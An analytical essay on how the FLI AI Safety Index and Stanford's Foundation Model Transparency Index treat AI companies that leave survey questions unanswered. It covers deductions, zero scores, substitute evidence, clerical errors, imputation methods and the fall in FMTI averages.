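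In 2024 companies could answer an open question with a link to a page that contained the answer. In 2026 FLI welcomed links to documents that "support your answers", which suggests that a link should accompany an answer and not replace it. Anthropic and Meta both included links in their replies about safety teams but did not give the headcount that FLI wanted.

The form of the question may also matter. Unlike most of the survey, the team question calls for a written reply in three parts, and a company can answer with team names without giving a headcount. When FLI asks how long outside testers had access to a model, it offers ranges, from less than one week to more than five weeks. In Winter 2025, four of the five companies that returned the survey chose a range. Companies may well be more sensitive about headcount than about testing time, but FLI has not yet tried offering headcount ranges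 such as "10 to 50", which would let them reveal less than an exact number.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation. In 2026 FLI passed the evidence to its reviewers 44 days after sending out the survey. Companies had somewhat less time than that, because FLI also had to add their answers to the grading sheets. But FLI wanted only an approximate number, and OpenAI and Anthropic already had most of their 2026 text from the previous edition.

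## Scoring silence as zero or with a deduction

An index maker that wants silence to lower a company's score can subtract a fixed amount when the company does not return the survey. It can also make returning the survey a graded indicator, or credit companies only for what they have shown, so that an undisclosed practice earns no credit, however good it is. FLI used a deduction in its first edition and has graded companies on returning the survey since. The FMTI team gives no credit for undisclosed information, and FLI's reviewers sometimes do much the same when they grade an empty cell.

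### The 2024 deduction and its two wordings

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) described its deduction in two ways in the same report. In the methods chapter, it wrote that it had taken "one grade step" off the score of any company that "chose not to engage" with its questions. In the grading sheet for Transparency & Communication, it told reviewers that it would "automatically deduct one grade point" from companies that "refused to send back our survey". It asked reviewers to ignore the survey in their own grades, so that no company would be penalized twice.

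The two descriptions imply deductions of different sizes. A step (about 0.3) would lower the overall score by 0.05, and a full point would lower it by 0.17, more than the 0.10 gap between xAI and Meta at the bottom of that year's table.

They may also differ in which companies they cover. FLI's sheet recorded OpenAI as having "Declined cooperation". It recorded that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had not engaged with the targeted questions and had pointed to public information. The methods chapter uses nearly the same words, so its penalty seems to apply to all four. "Refused" clearly fits only OpenAI. Meta had sent its links "in the interim", which suggested the survey might follow, and FLI's form allowed companies to answer open questions with a link. But none of the three returned the form, which a strict reader could count as a refusal. FLI did not publish a list of the companies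 it penalised or their scores before the deduction.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reissued the report in May 2025 without clearing this up, and left the original date of 11 December 2024 on the cover. It changed "Meta and Meta" to "Anthropic and Meta" in a sentence about carbon offsets, but the scorecard and both descriptions of the deduction are unchanged.

### Which reading fits the scores

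That year FLI considered a bonus for smaller companies but dropped it. In its report, FLI described the bonus as "1/3 extra point" in one place and "⅓ grade step" in another. So FLI used "step" at least once to mean a full point, and may have meant the same when it gave the size of the deduction.

The published scores point the same way. The table adds each possible deduction back to the four companies' scores for Transparency & Communication.

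| Company | Published score | If FLI took off 0.3 | If FLI took off 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.63 (D+) | 1.93 (C-) | 2.63 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.13 (D) | 1.43 (D+) | 2.13 (C) |
| OpenAI | 0.88 (D-) | 1.18 (D) | 1.88 (C-) |
| Meta | 0 (F) | 0 to 0.3 (F) | 0 to 1.0 (F to D) |

On FLI's scale for this domain, a C described a company that is moderately transparent and has acknowledged catastrophic risks, but whose lobbyists typically oppose safety regulation. A D described one that opposes regulation and does not acknowledge such risks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both lobbied against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, but their chief executives had signed a public statement on extinction risk, and both companies had published long safety evaluations. That is close to the description of a C, which is roughly the two companies' grade if FLI took off a full point.

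Anthropic's score of 1.63 is harder to explain with a small deduction. xAI scored 2.23 in this domain, helped by Musk's support for SB 1047, although FLI listed "None" for xAI's published safety evaluations. If FLI deducted only 0.3, the reviewers had graded Anthropic below xAI, despite Anthropic's four sets of published evaluations and its chief executive's repeated warnings about the risks. If FLI penalised only OpenAI, the reviewers themselves gave Anthropic 1.63, which would be even stranger. FLI therefore most likely deducted a full point from all four companies, but the panel disliked the companies' lobbying and may simply have graded harshly.

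Meta's zero could come from unanimous Fs, since its chief scientist had called fears of existential risk "preposterously ridiculous" and the scale reserved an F for companies that disparage such concerns. It could also come from a few Ds whose points the deduction removed. A deduction cannot take a company below zero, so the companies with the lowest grades lose the fewest points.

FLI's totals do not show whether it scored silence as zero or with a deduction. Meta's six domain scores average 0.67, but FLI published an overall score of 0.65. The difference would make sense if FLI had calculated a Transparency score of about -0.1 for Meta, printed it as 0 and used the negative number in the average. But Z.ai returned the survey, and its total is also too low, at 1.11 instead of 1.13. A small error elsewhere in the spreadsheet is a simpler explanation for both.

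FLI wrote that the deduction was meant to encourage participation. The introduction to the 2024 survey form doesn't mention the deduction, though FLI may have told companies about it by email. If FLI didn't tell them, the deduction could only have influenced participation in the next round, and FLI had stopped using it by then.

### From a deduction to an indicator

In the Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute made survey engagement one of six indicators in a domain now called Information Sharing. In explaining the grading, the institute mentions averaging the reviewers' grades but no deduction. The domain grew to ten indicators in Winter 2025 and still had ten in Summer 2026.

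The change moved the decision from FLI's staff to the reviewers, who can give the survey as much or as little weight as they like. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators equally and gave full marks for a returned survey and none for a missing one, the survey would be worth up to 0.72 points of a company's domain score in Summer 2025 and up to 0.43 in 2026. In the overall score, that is up to 0.12 and 0.07 points, which are between the two possible sizes of the 2024 deduction. Probably few reviewers score this mechanically.

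Two indicators in the 2026 domain measure cooperation with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself. One is the survey, and the other is whether a company had endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which FLI organised. Three more cover other voluntary schemes: reporting to the G7, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Half of the domain is therefore about voluntary participation, and a company that avoids voluntary schemes on principle can score lower on all five indicators without disclosing any less about its models.

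The grades give some idea of how much the survey counted. The table lists each company's Information Sharing grade and whether it returned the survey. The Winter 2025 grades are from the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A-, no survey | A-, survey | B+, survey |
| OpenAI | B, survey | B, survey | B-, survey |
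| Google DeepMind | B, no survey | C, survey | B-, survey |
| Meta | D, no survey | D-, no survey | D+, survey |
| Z.ai | D, survey | C-, survey | D, survey |
| xAI | C+, survey | C, survey | D, no survey |
| DeepSeek | F, no survey | C-, no survey | D-, no survey |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not covered | D+, no survey | D, no survey |
| Mistral | Not covered | Not covered | D-, no survey |

Anthropic got an A- both in Summer 2025, when it did not answer the survey, and the following winter, when it did. Google DeepMind's grade fell from a B to a C when it first returned the survey, and DeepSeek's rose from an F to a C- although it did not return one. FLI added indicators between the two editions, so the grades are not strictly comparable, but other things clearly mattered much more than whether a company answered.

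xAI and Meta look like better evidence that the survey counts. xAI's grade fell by a full point when it stopped answering, and Meta's rose from a D- to a D+ when it started. But Z.ai's grade fell from a C- to a D over the same period although it answered both times, and in 2026 Z.ai had the same grade as xAI and Alibaba Cloud, which had not answered. If the survey had any effect in 2026, it was probably no more than a step or two.

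A missing survey can also lower grades in other domains, because the answers serve as evidence there too. Z.ai's answers helped it in 2024. FLI listed one page of published safety evaluations for Z.ai under Transparency & Communication, followed by claims from the survey, including that the company informs the government about large training runs and shares its safety tests before release. Z.ai scored 2.17, the second-highest in the domain. FLI cannot check such survey claims and says it has to assume official reports are truthful.

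FLI also prints a "Survey Responses" line below the grades on its scorecard, so readers can see which companies did not answer even if no reviewer took that into account.

### No credit for what a company does not disclose

A company starts with no points on the FMTI and scores zero on any indicator for which the scorers find no disclosure. That zero counts toward the total like any other, with no deduction for silence.

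Because the FMTI measures disclosure, a zero for missing information is accurate and involves no guess about what the company does in private. In its 2024 sheets, the Future of Life Institute reproduced results from that year's FMTI, which had 32 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 7 of the 32, Google 6 and Meta 15. OpenAI must have used data and computing power to train GPT-4, so its 25 zeros show only that it did not describe what went into the model well enough.

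For things that may not exist, such as a whistleblower policy, a zero score is more ambiguous. A safety headcount falls in between, because every company has one but the number could be zero. If the FMTI scored headcounts, a company that reported three safety researchers would outscore one that did not disclose its 300, so the score would be a badly misleading measure of safety resourcing.

A zero can also mean that a company disclosed something, but too little. Stanford CRFM tightened its criteria in 2025 to require useful disclosures, so a vague statement good enough for a point in 2024 may have earned none a year later.

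The team applied the rule only to individual indicators. Anthropic sent no report in 2025 and would have scored 0 out of 100 if the team had counted that as disclosing nothing. Instead, the team prepared a report on the company.

FLI did not apply the FMTI's rule when it used the FMTI's results. xAI and Z.ai had no 2024 score, and FLI entered "No Information available" for both. A reviewer who saw only FLI's sheet would not have known that the FMTI team had asked xAI for a report and received none, but had not asked Z.ai.

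### How FLI's reviewers grade an empty cell

FLI's staff recorded gaps in the 2024 sheets in several ways. They entered "None" for xAI's rewards to outsiders who find flaws in its models, and "No information available" for xAI's military work and for Google DeepMind's arrangements for outside researchers after a model's release. "None" means that xAI offers no such rewards, while "No information available" means that FLI does not know. The general instructions to reviewers did not explain how to grade either entry.

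That year, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks would make a company add safeguards or stop development. FLI wrote that the reviewers could therefore assess only those three. The other three companies had published none, but each still received a score of exactly 0.35 in that domain.

The panel had seven members, and at least four graded each domain. With four to seven reviewers using ordinary letter grades, an average of 0.35 is possible only if half gave a D- (0.7) and half gave an F (0). So the reviewers split evenly over each of the three companies that had no framework to show. The D- may have been partial credit for the pledge to write a framework, which xAI, Meta and Z.ai had all signed in Seoul. Or some reviewers may have hesitated to give the lowest possible grade to a document they had never seen.

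The reviewers agreed more often in the Summer 2025 edition. In Risk Assessment, the Future of Life Institute reported scores of 0 for xAI and DeepSeek, so every reviewer gave both companies an F. xAI had returned the survey and DeepSeek had not, but xAI's answers did not raise its grade in this domain.

In its 2026 advice to xAI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) treated missing evidence as a finding. It wrote that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at the company and recommended that it "build a substantial safety team". The lack of evidence is hard to dispute, since xAI had sent no survey that year, but the recommendation assumes that the team does not exist. If FLI had thought that xAI might have a team it had not described, it would more naturally have advised the company to describe that team.

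FLI had some earlier evidence, as xAI had reported four people working on safety in summer 2025. FLI may have considered four too few to be "meaningful" for a company of xAI's size, or it may have had reason to think that they had left. The 2026 recommendation doesn't make clear whether FLI thought the team was small, thought it was gone, or didn't know. The answer probably didn't affect the grade, because xAI has received an F for Existential Safety in all four editions, including the three for which it answered the survey.

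FLI worded its advice on safety frameworks more carefully. It told Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to "publish" a full framework, and wrote that the three Chinese companies had no *published* framework. It also advised the Chinese companies to "establish and publicize" a whistleblower policy, advice that applies whether a company has no policy or a private one.

### The split over governance

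The reviewers' disagreement is easiest to see in Governance & Accountability, where much of the evidence is about whistleblowing and companies rarely publish their policies. In 2026 some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others noted that these companies had no reported cases of whistleblowing or retaliation. Those reviewers treated the lack of reported cases as mildly good news, which is generous, because there will also be few reported cases at a company whose employees have no safe way to report problems.

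Even if some reviewers took the generous view and gave credit for the clean record, all three companies received an F, which on FLI's scale means the panel's average was below 0.7. Z.ai and DeepSeek had each received a D in the same domain half a year earlier.

Z.ai's drop is odd because the company had told FLI that its answers on whistleblowing had not changed since the previous year, and FLI had kept the same four indicators. Something else about Z.ai's governance may have worsened, the other panel members may have become stricter, or the one new member, the governance researcher Robert Trager, may have graded lower than the rest. Reviewers may also have taken "no changes" as a refusal to answer and marked Z.ai down for it. FLI does not publish enough to decide between these explanations.

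FLI gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word, although only Z.ai had returned the survey. One recommendation rests on the finding that there is "no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel". But in 2024 Z.ai told FLI that it worked with an outside firm on whistleblower protection and had an anonymous process for raising concerns with its board. Z.ai may have ended those arrangements, or FLI may have doubted that they amounted to a clear channel. Even so, a company that has described a channel is in a different position from one that has said nothing.

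### "Has none" and "has not said"

In the 2024 survey, xAI was criticised for a weakness it had admitted, while Meta, which had not filled in the form, escaped criticism on the same point. xAI told FLI that it had no internal body to review model releases, and the reviewers criticised it for lacking one. FLI's entry on Meta's internal review began "No information available", and the published summary of the reviewers' comments on Meta does not mention a review board. Meta scored 0.80 for governance and xAI 0.57, but xAI had other weaknesses, including one also known from its own answers, that Musk was its only director.

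A deduction can offset this advantage of silence only if it lowers a company's grade by more than honest answers would. Taking a full point off one domain lowers the overall grade by 0.17. If frank answers would lower a company's grade by half a point in each of three domains, its overall grade would fall by 0.25, so it would do better to stay silent and take the deduction.

On the 2024 scale for Governance & Accountability, an F stood for "No responsible governance mechanisms to protect public safety". That is a fair description of a company that has said it has no such mechanisms, but a guess about a company that has not said whether it has any. FLI's scorecard uses the same letter for both.

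## Filling the gap from other evidence

When a company leaves a question unanswered, the index maker can look for the information elsewhere instead of giving a zero or an F. The FMTI team searches only what companies have published themselves, and it lets them correct the result. FLI searches more widely, but its methods chapter describes no step in which companies check its findings.

### How the FMTI team wrote reports for absent companies

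In 2025, sixteen companies did not send the FMTI team a report. Wan and colleagues wrote reports for six of them, which they chose for their importance. Anthropic and xAI were at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba were leading Chinese developers, Midjourney developed image generators, and Mistral was European.

The team did the research in May and June 2025, while the seven participating companies were writing their own reports. It returned to its 2023 method and looked for evidence on each of the 100 indicators. It searched company websites, GitHub pages, research papers, reports to regulators, and model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. A Chinese-speaking team member handled the material that Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published in English, and did an extra round of searching for both companies.

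The team excluded press reports because a company may not have confirmed them and they might bias the results. This rule is sensible for an index of disclosure, because a newspaper leak may tell the public how a company trained its model even though the company hasn't disclosed it.

In parallel, the team ran an AI agent on the same six companies. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten web searches of the company's own sites and open any PDFs it found. It returned a score of 0 or 1, a confidence level, its evidence with links, a list of what was missing, and a justification. The team merged the relevant evidence and reasoning with its own findings but did not use the scores.

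The agent found more than it missed overall, but its usefulness varied by topic. It added information on an average of 0.5 indicators per company about what goes into a model, and missed information on 2.8. For indicators about the use of models after release, it added information on 8.7 and missed it on 2.7. Wan and colleagues think this is because training details tend to be deep inside a few long documents, which people read better than the agent does. The 2023 edition relied only on human searchers, so it may well have missed some scattered policy pages.

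The team built the agent on Claude 4, so an Anthropic model gathered evidence about Anthropic and its competitors. The counts show no obvious favouritism. The agent added information on 13 indicators for Anthropic and missed information on 9, both close to its averages for the six companies. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so the team had to review everything it found.

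After scoring the drafts, the team sent them to the six companies for correction, but only Anthropic and DeepSeek took part at this stage, according to Wan and colleagues. The reports on Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI therefore seem to be almost entirely the work of outsiders, although the team sent every company its final report for validation before publication. Wan and colleagues say their searches mostly erred by missing information, so the scores for these four are probably a little low even for what the companies had published. Outsiders also cannot find what a company has never published, which is the main reason team-prepared reports scored about half as high as those the companies prepared themselves.

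### What Anthropic added to its report

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* combines the team's research with Anthropic's replies. The entry on web crawling begins with a passage from the document Anthropic published with Claude 4, followed by findings with links that appear to be the agent's. Elsewhere Anthropic writes in the first person. It argued that it deserved the point for basic model properties because it had published most of them, but the team still gave it zero because it had not disclosed the model's size, components or architecture. Wan and colleagues counted 27 of the 100 indicators for which Anthropic gave the same reply, that the information was proprietary.

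Two of the zeros concern safety resourcing. Anthropic called the division of computing power among its teams proprietary. When asked for an organisation chart with headcounts, it replied that it could not provide reliable figures because it was always hiring and teams changed. It added that publishing them could be a security risk for employees who work on sensitive parts of the model. This is the closest Anthropic has come to explaining publicly why it gives FLI the names of its safety teams but not their size.

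Neither reason is strong for FLI's question, which asks only for an approximate number. A rapidly growing company can still say "about 100" or "more than 200", and the security concern is more plausible for a detailed chart than for a single total. But neither reason suggests that the number is small.

Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic engaged so extensively that they cannot tell whether its total effort fell between 2024 and 2025. In practice its report was closer to a joint one, so grouping Anthropic with xAI as companies that did not take part is misleading.

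### What FLI uses instead of an answer

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has good reason to accept press reports, because it is trying to grade safety practice. It prefers documents from the companies themselves, but credits investigative journalism with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, also shared its evidence on those frameworks with FLI, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative supported FLI's research on whistleblowing policies.

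These substitutes work better for some subjects than others. Four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are results on safety benchmarks, which evaluators can run on a model without the company's help. In 2026, Alibaba Cloud got a C- in this domain without returning a survey, while Meta returned one and got a D-. Governance is harder to observe from outside because internal policies leave few public traces.

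The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2025 evidence on whistleblowing gives an idea of what desk research can find. In the summer edition, FLI noted that OpenAI and xAI had each answered all 16 relevant survey questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had not returned the survey, so FLI searched for public documents. It found Meta's code of conduct and reporting hotline, a commitment in Anthropic's safety framework, and the code of conduct of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company. Alphabet's code covers Google DeepMind's staff, but a group-wide code is unlikely to explain what happens when a researcher reports a dangerous model.

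Meta's later survey response shows how much such a search can miss. In 2026, Meta told FLI that its code of conduct only summarized a comprehensive internal policy. According to Meta, the policy covers breaches of its safety framework and pressure to suppress safety concerns, and it protects former employees, contractors and suppliers. Some of this may be new since 2025, but FLI could hardly have learned it from the public documents it had found.

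Outside evidence can also reveal things that a company would rather leave out. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked whether companies' agreements with staff contained non-disparagement clauses (bans on criticising the company) that could deter people from raising safety concerns. Meta seems to have left that question blank. In its 2026 recommendations, FLI criticised Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which FLI must have learned about elsewhere. This finding was much more informative than a zero for the missing answer.

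### Other people's positions and national laws

Some substitutes are only loosely connected to the company. For both Google DeepMind and Meta, FLI recorded that a trade association had opposed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill. Google and Meta belong to the association, but members do not always agree with what it does. Under OpenAI, FLI listed a political group that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped set up, along with an OpenAI executive's statement that the company does not directly fund such groups. For Mistral's view of extreme risks, FLI relied on press interviews with the chief executive, some from 2024.

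FLI words these entries so that reviewers can see whose position each one describes, but reviewers may still treat the association's opposition as the company's. Anthropic, by contrast, had publicly endorsed the Illinois bill, so FLI could record that directly.

National law can also fill a gap. FLI includes a description of Chinese AI regulation in the evidence for each domain, and its recommendations say that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected this regulatory environment. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for Safety Frameworks although neither had published a framework, probably because some reviewers assumed that the companies did at least what the law required.

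That is a reasonable guess, but FLI's reviewers don't seem to have applied it consistently. DeepSeek works under the same laws and got an F, as did Mistral, which is subject to the EU's AI Act. FLI mapped EU and American state rules onto its indicators too, but told reviewers to use the mapping only as context.

Reviewers also draw on their own knowledge. FLI asks them to use their expert judgement and admits that their backgrounds shape their grades. A reviewer who has worked with a company's researchers may fill in a missing answer with what they know, while one who has not may treat it as a failure. The published comments rarely make clear which facts came from FLI's sheets. Outside knowledge could help or hurt the companies that reviewers know well, and most of the panel is probably less familiar with Mistral and the Chinese companies.

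In 2026 FLI sent the sheets to its reviewers on the day it stopped collecting evidence, so companies had no time to comment on them. A company can supply information through the survey, but if FLI misreads a document, the company may not find out until the grades are public.

### Answers carried forward from an earlier year

In 2026, Z.ai and Google DeepMind chose "No changes since last year" on whistleblowing, offering their old answers as a different kind of substitute. The option invited them to clarify anything that needed it, but neither appears to have done so.

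It isn't obvious which answers Google DeepMind and Z.ai meant, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran two surveys in 2025. Google DeepMind returned only the winter one, so it must have meant that. Z.ai returned both and probably meant the winter one, since it was more recent. In the summer edition, FLI had entered "No transparency" for Z.ai's whistleblowing policy, so if Z.ai meant its summer answers, it was confirming that it still disclosed nothing about the policy.

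Medical researchers do something similar when a patient drops out of a trial and they reuse the patient's last measurement, assuming that nothing has changed since. FLI is in a better position because the companies said that nothing had changed. But the reader has to find the old form, and any vague or incomplete answer on it stays that way for another year. Policies can also change quickly. Anthropic told FLI that in February 2026, a few months after the winter survey, it had released an updated policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework.

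Despite their identical answers, Google DeepMind got a C- for Governance & Accountability and Z.ai got an F. Alibaba Cloud, which returned no survey, got a D-. The reviewers must have relied mostly on other evidence, including whatever FLI already had on file.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also reuses its own earlier findings. In its evidence on companies' dealings with lawmakers, it separates new material from a "Recap from Winter 2025". xAI's recap includes Musk's 2024 post supporting SB 1047, the only time FLI records the company or its chief executive taking a side on an AI safety law. The label lets reviewers decide how much weight to give a two-year-old post.

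The FMTI team is stricter about old material. Stanford CRFM acknowledged that Anthropic had once published the instructions it gave to people who produce training data, but gave the company no point because it was unclear whether they still applied. The team applied the same reasoning to the stages of model training. If the old material was complete, a statement that nothing had changed might have earned the point in both cases. So the "No changes" option is a good idea in principle, but FLI should reprint the old answers next to it.

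Before its questions on outside testing, FLI's 2026 survey form had an outdated list of each company's frontier model, which still named GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered about newer models and mostly made that clear. Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no independent tests before release but didn't name a model, so it could have meant either GLM-4.6, which was on FLI's list, or a later one.

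### Answers in the wrong column

Even when a company answers, the index maker can lose or misplace the answer. The 2026 appendix contains at least one such mistake and probably two.

FLI also printed Google DeepMind's answer about its tested model in OpenAI's column. There is little doubt whose answer it is, because the text mentions "FSF" reports, named after Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In it, Google DeepMind admits that it made small changes after the tests and did not mention them in the model card summary. A reader who looks only at OpenAI's column would blame OpenAI for this. OpenAI's real answer, if it gave one, is missing.

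The other case concerns who oversees whistleblowing. The answer that seems to be in Anthropic's column begins "Meta maintains a comprehensive whistleblower and complaint policy" and refers to Meta's safety framework. Meta's own cell contains only the option label "Other", with no explanation. FLI may have swapped the two answers and lost Anthropic's explanation.

There are also smaller errors. FLI's printed list of options for the first whistleblowing question appears to leave out "No changes since last year", although two companies chose it. The options for a question about readable model reasoning include a stray "[No.]" that could be someone's answer.

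These errors were easier to make in the 2026 appendix because FLI put five companies side by side in one wide table. In summer 2025, FLI linked to a separate file for each company's responses, so an answer could not end up in a competitor's column. The errors could have affected grades if they were already in the copies FLI gave its reviewers, but it is unclear whether they were. The companies would probably have caught both errors if FLI had sent each one its own column before publication.

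The FMTI paper also has clerical problems, though they affect scores rather than answers. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's 2025 score as 46 in one passage and 43 in another, and Meta's as 31 and 28. The lower figures may be provisional scores left in the text after the companies' corrections. The higher figures are the ones to use because they fit the comparisons with other companies and with 2024.

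### Estimating a missing number

Statisticians have more formal ways to fill gaps, such as imputation, which replaces a missing value with an estimate, usually by a fixed rule that others can check. Neither FLI nor the FMTI team appears to use it. The FMTI team does not need to, because it scores only disclosure. Imputation is more relevant to FLI, since a safety headcount exists whether or not a company reports it.

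Whether imputation works depends on why the value is missing. The statistician Donald Rubin set out the central distinction in 1976, and textbooks now usually describe three situations:

- The gap has nothing to do with the company or the number. An answer that FLI lost while copying a table would be an example. Statisticians call this "missing completely at random".
- The gap depends on things the index maker can see, such as a company's size, but among companies of the same size it has nothing to do with the number. The confusing name for this is "missing at random".
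- The gap depends on the number itself. A company might stay silent because it has only three safety researchers and is embarrassed. This is "missing not at random".

An invented example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose an index asks five firms for their safety headcounts and two of them, D and E, don't answer. Their total technical staff is public.

| Invented firm | Technical staff | Safety staff reported | Gap filled with the average | Gap filled from the firm closest in size | Gap filled with several plausible values |
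|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 200 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 900 | Missing | 43 | 100 | 90, 45 or 18 |
| E | 300 | Missing | 43 | 4 | 30, 15 or 6 |

The simplest method gives both silent firms the average of 100, 25 and 4, which is 43. That would mean 14 percent of E's technical staff work on safety, a higher share than at any firm that answered. Filling in the average gives a fair estimate of the group's mean if the gaps are completely random. Even then, it is a poor way to rank individual firms, because it gives every silent firm the same number and understates how much firms differ.

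Copying from the most similar firm assigns D firm A's headcount of 100 and E firm C's headcount of 4. This is reasonable if firm size explains both the headcount and the failure to answer. It fails if the firms differ in some other way that matters, for example if A is a safety-minded laboratory and D mostly sells advertising. The result also looks more precise than it is, since D ties for first place based on A's headcount.

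The last column uses the share of staff who work on safety, which is 10 percent at A, 5 percent at B and 2 percent at C. Applying these shares gives 90, 45 or 18 safety staff at D and 30, 15 or 6 at E. The analyst picks one of these values at random for D and one for E, ranks the firms, and repeats this many times. Across the nine possible combinations, D comes second in six, B in two and E in one. C is always last. This method, called multiple imputation, shows which parts of a ranking are uncertain. A full version would also allow for shares that none of the three firms reported, and with so few firms the range would be very wide.

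Multiple imputation normally assumes that firms that didn't answer resemble those that did, once size is taken into account. Suppose D has 120 safety staff and keeps quiet so that competitors can't poach them, while E has none and keeps quiet out of embarrassment. All three methods then give too low a figure for D and too high a figure for E. A score of zero would be right for E but off by 120 for D. Readers couldn't detect any of these errors from the table.

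An analyst who suspects this can test how much it would matter. If silent firms devote only half as large a share to safety as the others, D's possible values drop to 45, about 22 and 9, and D beats B in one of the three cases instead of two. The test shows how pessimistic a reader must be before the ranking changes, though it doesn't establish the true share.

FLI has too few real headcounts to use any of these methods. In 2026 the only figure was Z.ai's "10+", so the average would give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind about ten safety staff each. The company most similar to Anthropic is probably OpenAI, which gave no number either. The FMTI data do not help much. Wan and colleagues report that only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed how they organise the staff behind their models, and all three mainly serve business customers and are much less like Anthropic than OpenAI is.

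The few known cases are also mixed evidence about why companies stay silent. Z.ai gave a headcount only months after refusing to, so it was probably not hiding a zero, while xAI openly admitted in 2024 that it had no safety team. But these are two of the smaller developers in the index, so their behaviour is weak evidence about why a company the size of Google leaves the question blank.

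## Leaving out the question or the company

When a company doesn't answer a question and there is no good substitute for the answer, the index maker can drop the question for every company, drop the company from the index, or average the company's score over the questions it did answer. None of these methods requires guessing what the company does in private, but they let companies influence what the index measures and sometimes whether they appear in it.

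### Questions that companies rarely answer

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose indicators partly by whether the evidence could tell companies apart, and left out safety precautions for which "conclusive differential evidence was unavailable". In 2026 it gave the example of spending to protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Companies rarely disclose that spending, so FLI looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a loose substitute, because a company can test carefully whether its model would help hackers and still do too little to stop them from stealing it.

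Safety resourcing is missing, probably for the same reason. None of FLI's 42 indicators in 2024 was about the size or budget of safety teams, and neither is any indicator on the 2026 list, which is almost unchanged from Winter 2025. Some numbers reached the reviewers anyway. In 2024, for example, FLI mentioned Z.ai's five watermark researchers under the watermarking indicator.

The closest FLI comes to scoring resources is one of 29 items in its 2026 comparison of whistleblowing policies. The item covers whether the people who investigate reports have enough expertise and resources. Anthropic and Google DeepMind got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Meta 5, xAI 3, and the other four companies 0. The item does not cover resources for safety research.

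FLI's rule makes sense within a single edition, because reviewers may guess when they see a column of blanks. Over several editions, though, the rule leads the index to measure resourcing less as companies disclose less about it. After getting few numbers on staff and money in 2024, FLI dropped most of those questions from its survey, which made it even less likely to get the evidence an indicator would need.

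FLI asks reviewers to grade companies against an absolute standard, so a practice that no company can demonstrate should lower every company's grade. Dropping a question on which all the companies look the same would lose little only if FLI just ranked them. FLI already accepts this in its whistleblowing comparison, where it kept the five of 29 items on which all nine companies got 0, including outside certification of the reporting system. It could likewise add a row for safety staffing.

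The FMTI team keeps some questions that nobody answers. Wan and colleagues report that in 2025 no company earned the point for disclosing how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. The team also rewrites questions to make them easier to answer. In 2024 no developer scored on any of four indicators about the real-world impact of its model. The team kept the one on where users are and replaced the other three with narrower questions, such as which five enterprises use the model most.

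Asking companies can also produce the missing evidence. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research on 16 companies that had promised the White House that they would protect their model weights. Eleven had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. The FMTI team then made protection against model theft an indicator, and 8 of the 13 companies in its 2025 edition earned the point, some with information they had not published before. The two counts cover different companies, and describing security measures is easier than publishing a security budget. Still, the indicator is close to the subject FLI says it cannot assess.

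### Companies that get no score

For the May 2024 edition, the FMTI team scored only the 14 developers that sent it a report. The five that sent no report got no score, so the average of 57.93 excludes them. The team could have scored them from public sources, as it did in 2023 for Cohere and Inflection, neither of which was among that year's four highest scorers.

The average of 58 therefore comes from companies that were willing to report on 100 indicators, and they were probably more open than the rest. Some told the team that they took part because their customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. Each company also chose which of its models the team would score, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have picked its most transparent one. Information that companies disclosed for the first time during the process added 14.2 points to the average,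 and companies that stayed away had no chance to earn those points.

If the five missing developers had all scored zero, the average for all 19 would have been 42.7. That is too low, because some of their public documents would have earned points. If they had averaged 25, as the six companies with team-prepared reports did in 2025, the average would have been about 49. This second estimate is rough, because the 2025 indicators were different.

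Leaving out absent companies also gives a weak company a reason not to take part. Adept, a start-up, sent a report in 2024 and finished last with 33 points, while xAI sent none and had no rank. In 2025 the FMTI team removed this advantage for six companies by preparing their reports itself, and xAI tied for last place. But Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined that year and have no score. Wan and colleagues count ten such companies, though they name only nine.

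### The fall from 58 to 40

Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the FMTI average fell 17.2 points, from 57.93 to 40.69. Wan and colleagues present this as a decline in transparency, but they also warn that the companies, indicators, models and ways of reporting had changed. The 2024 and 2025 papers contain enough scores to separate out the effect of the change in companies, since the team scored nine companies in both years.

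| Company | May 2024 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | -9 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | -2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | -5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | -6 |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | -29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | -37 |
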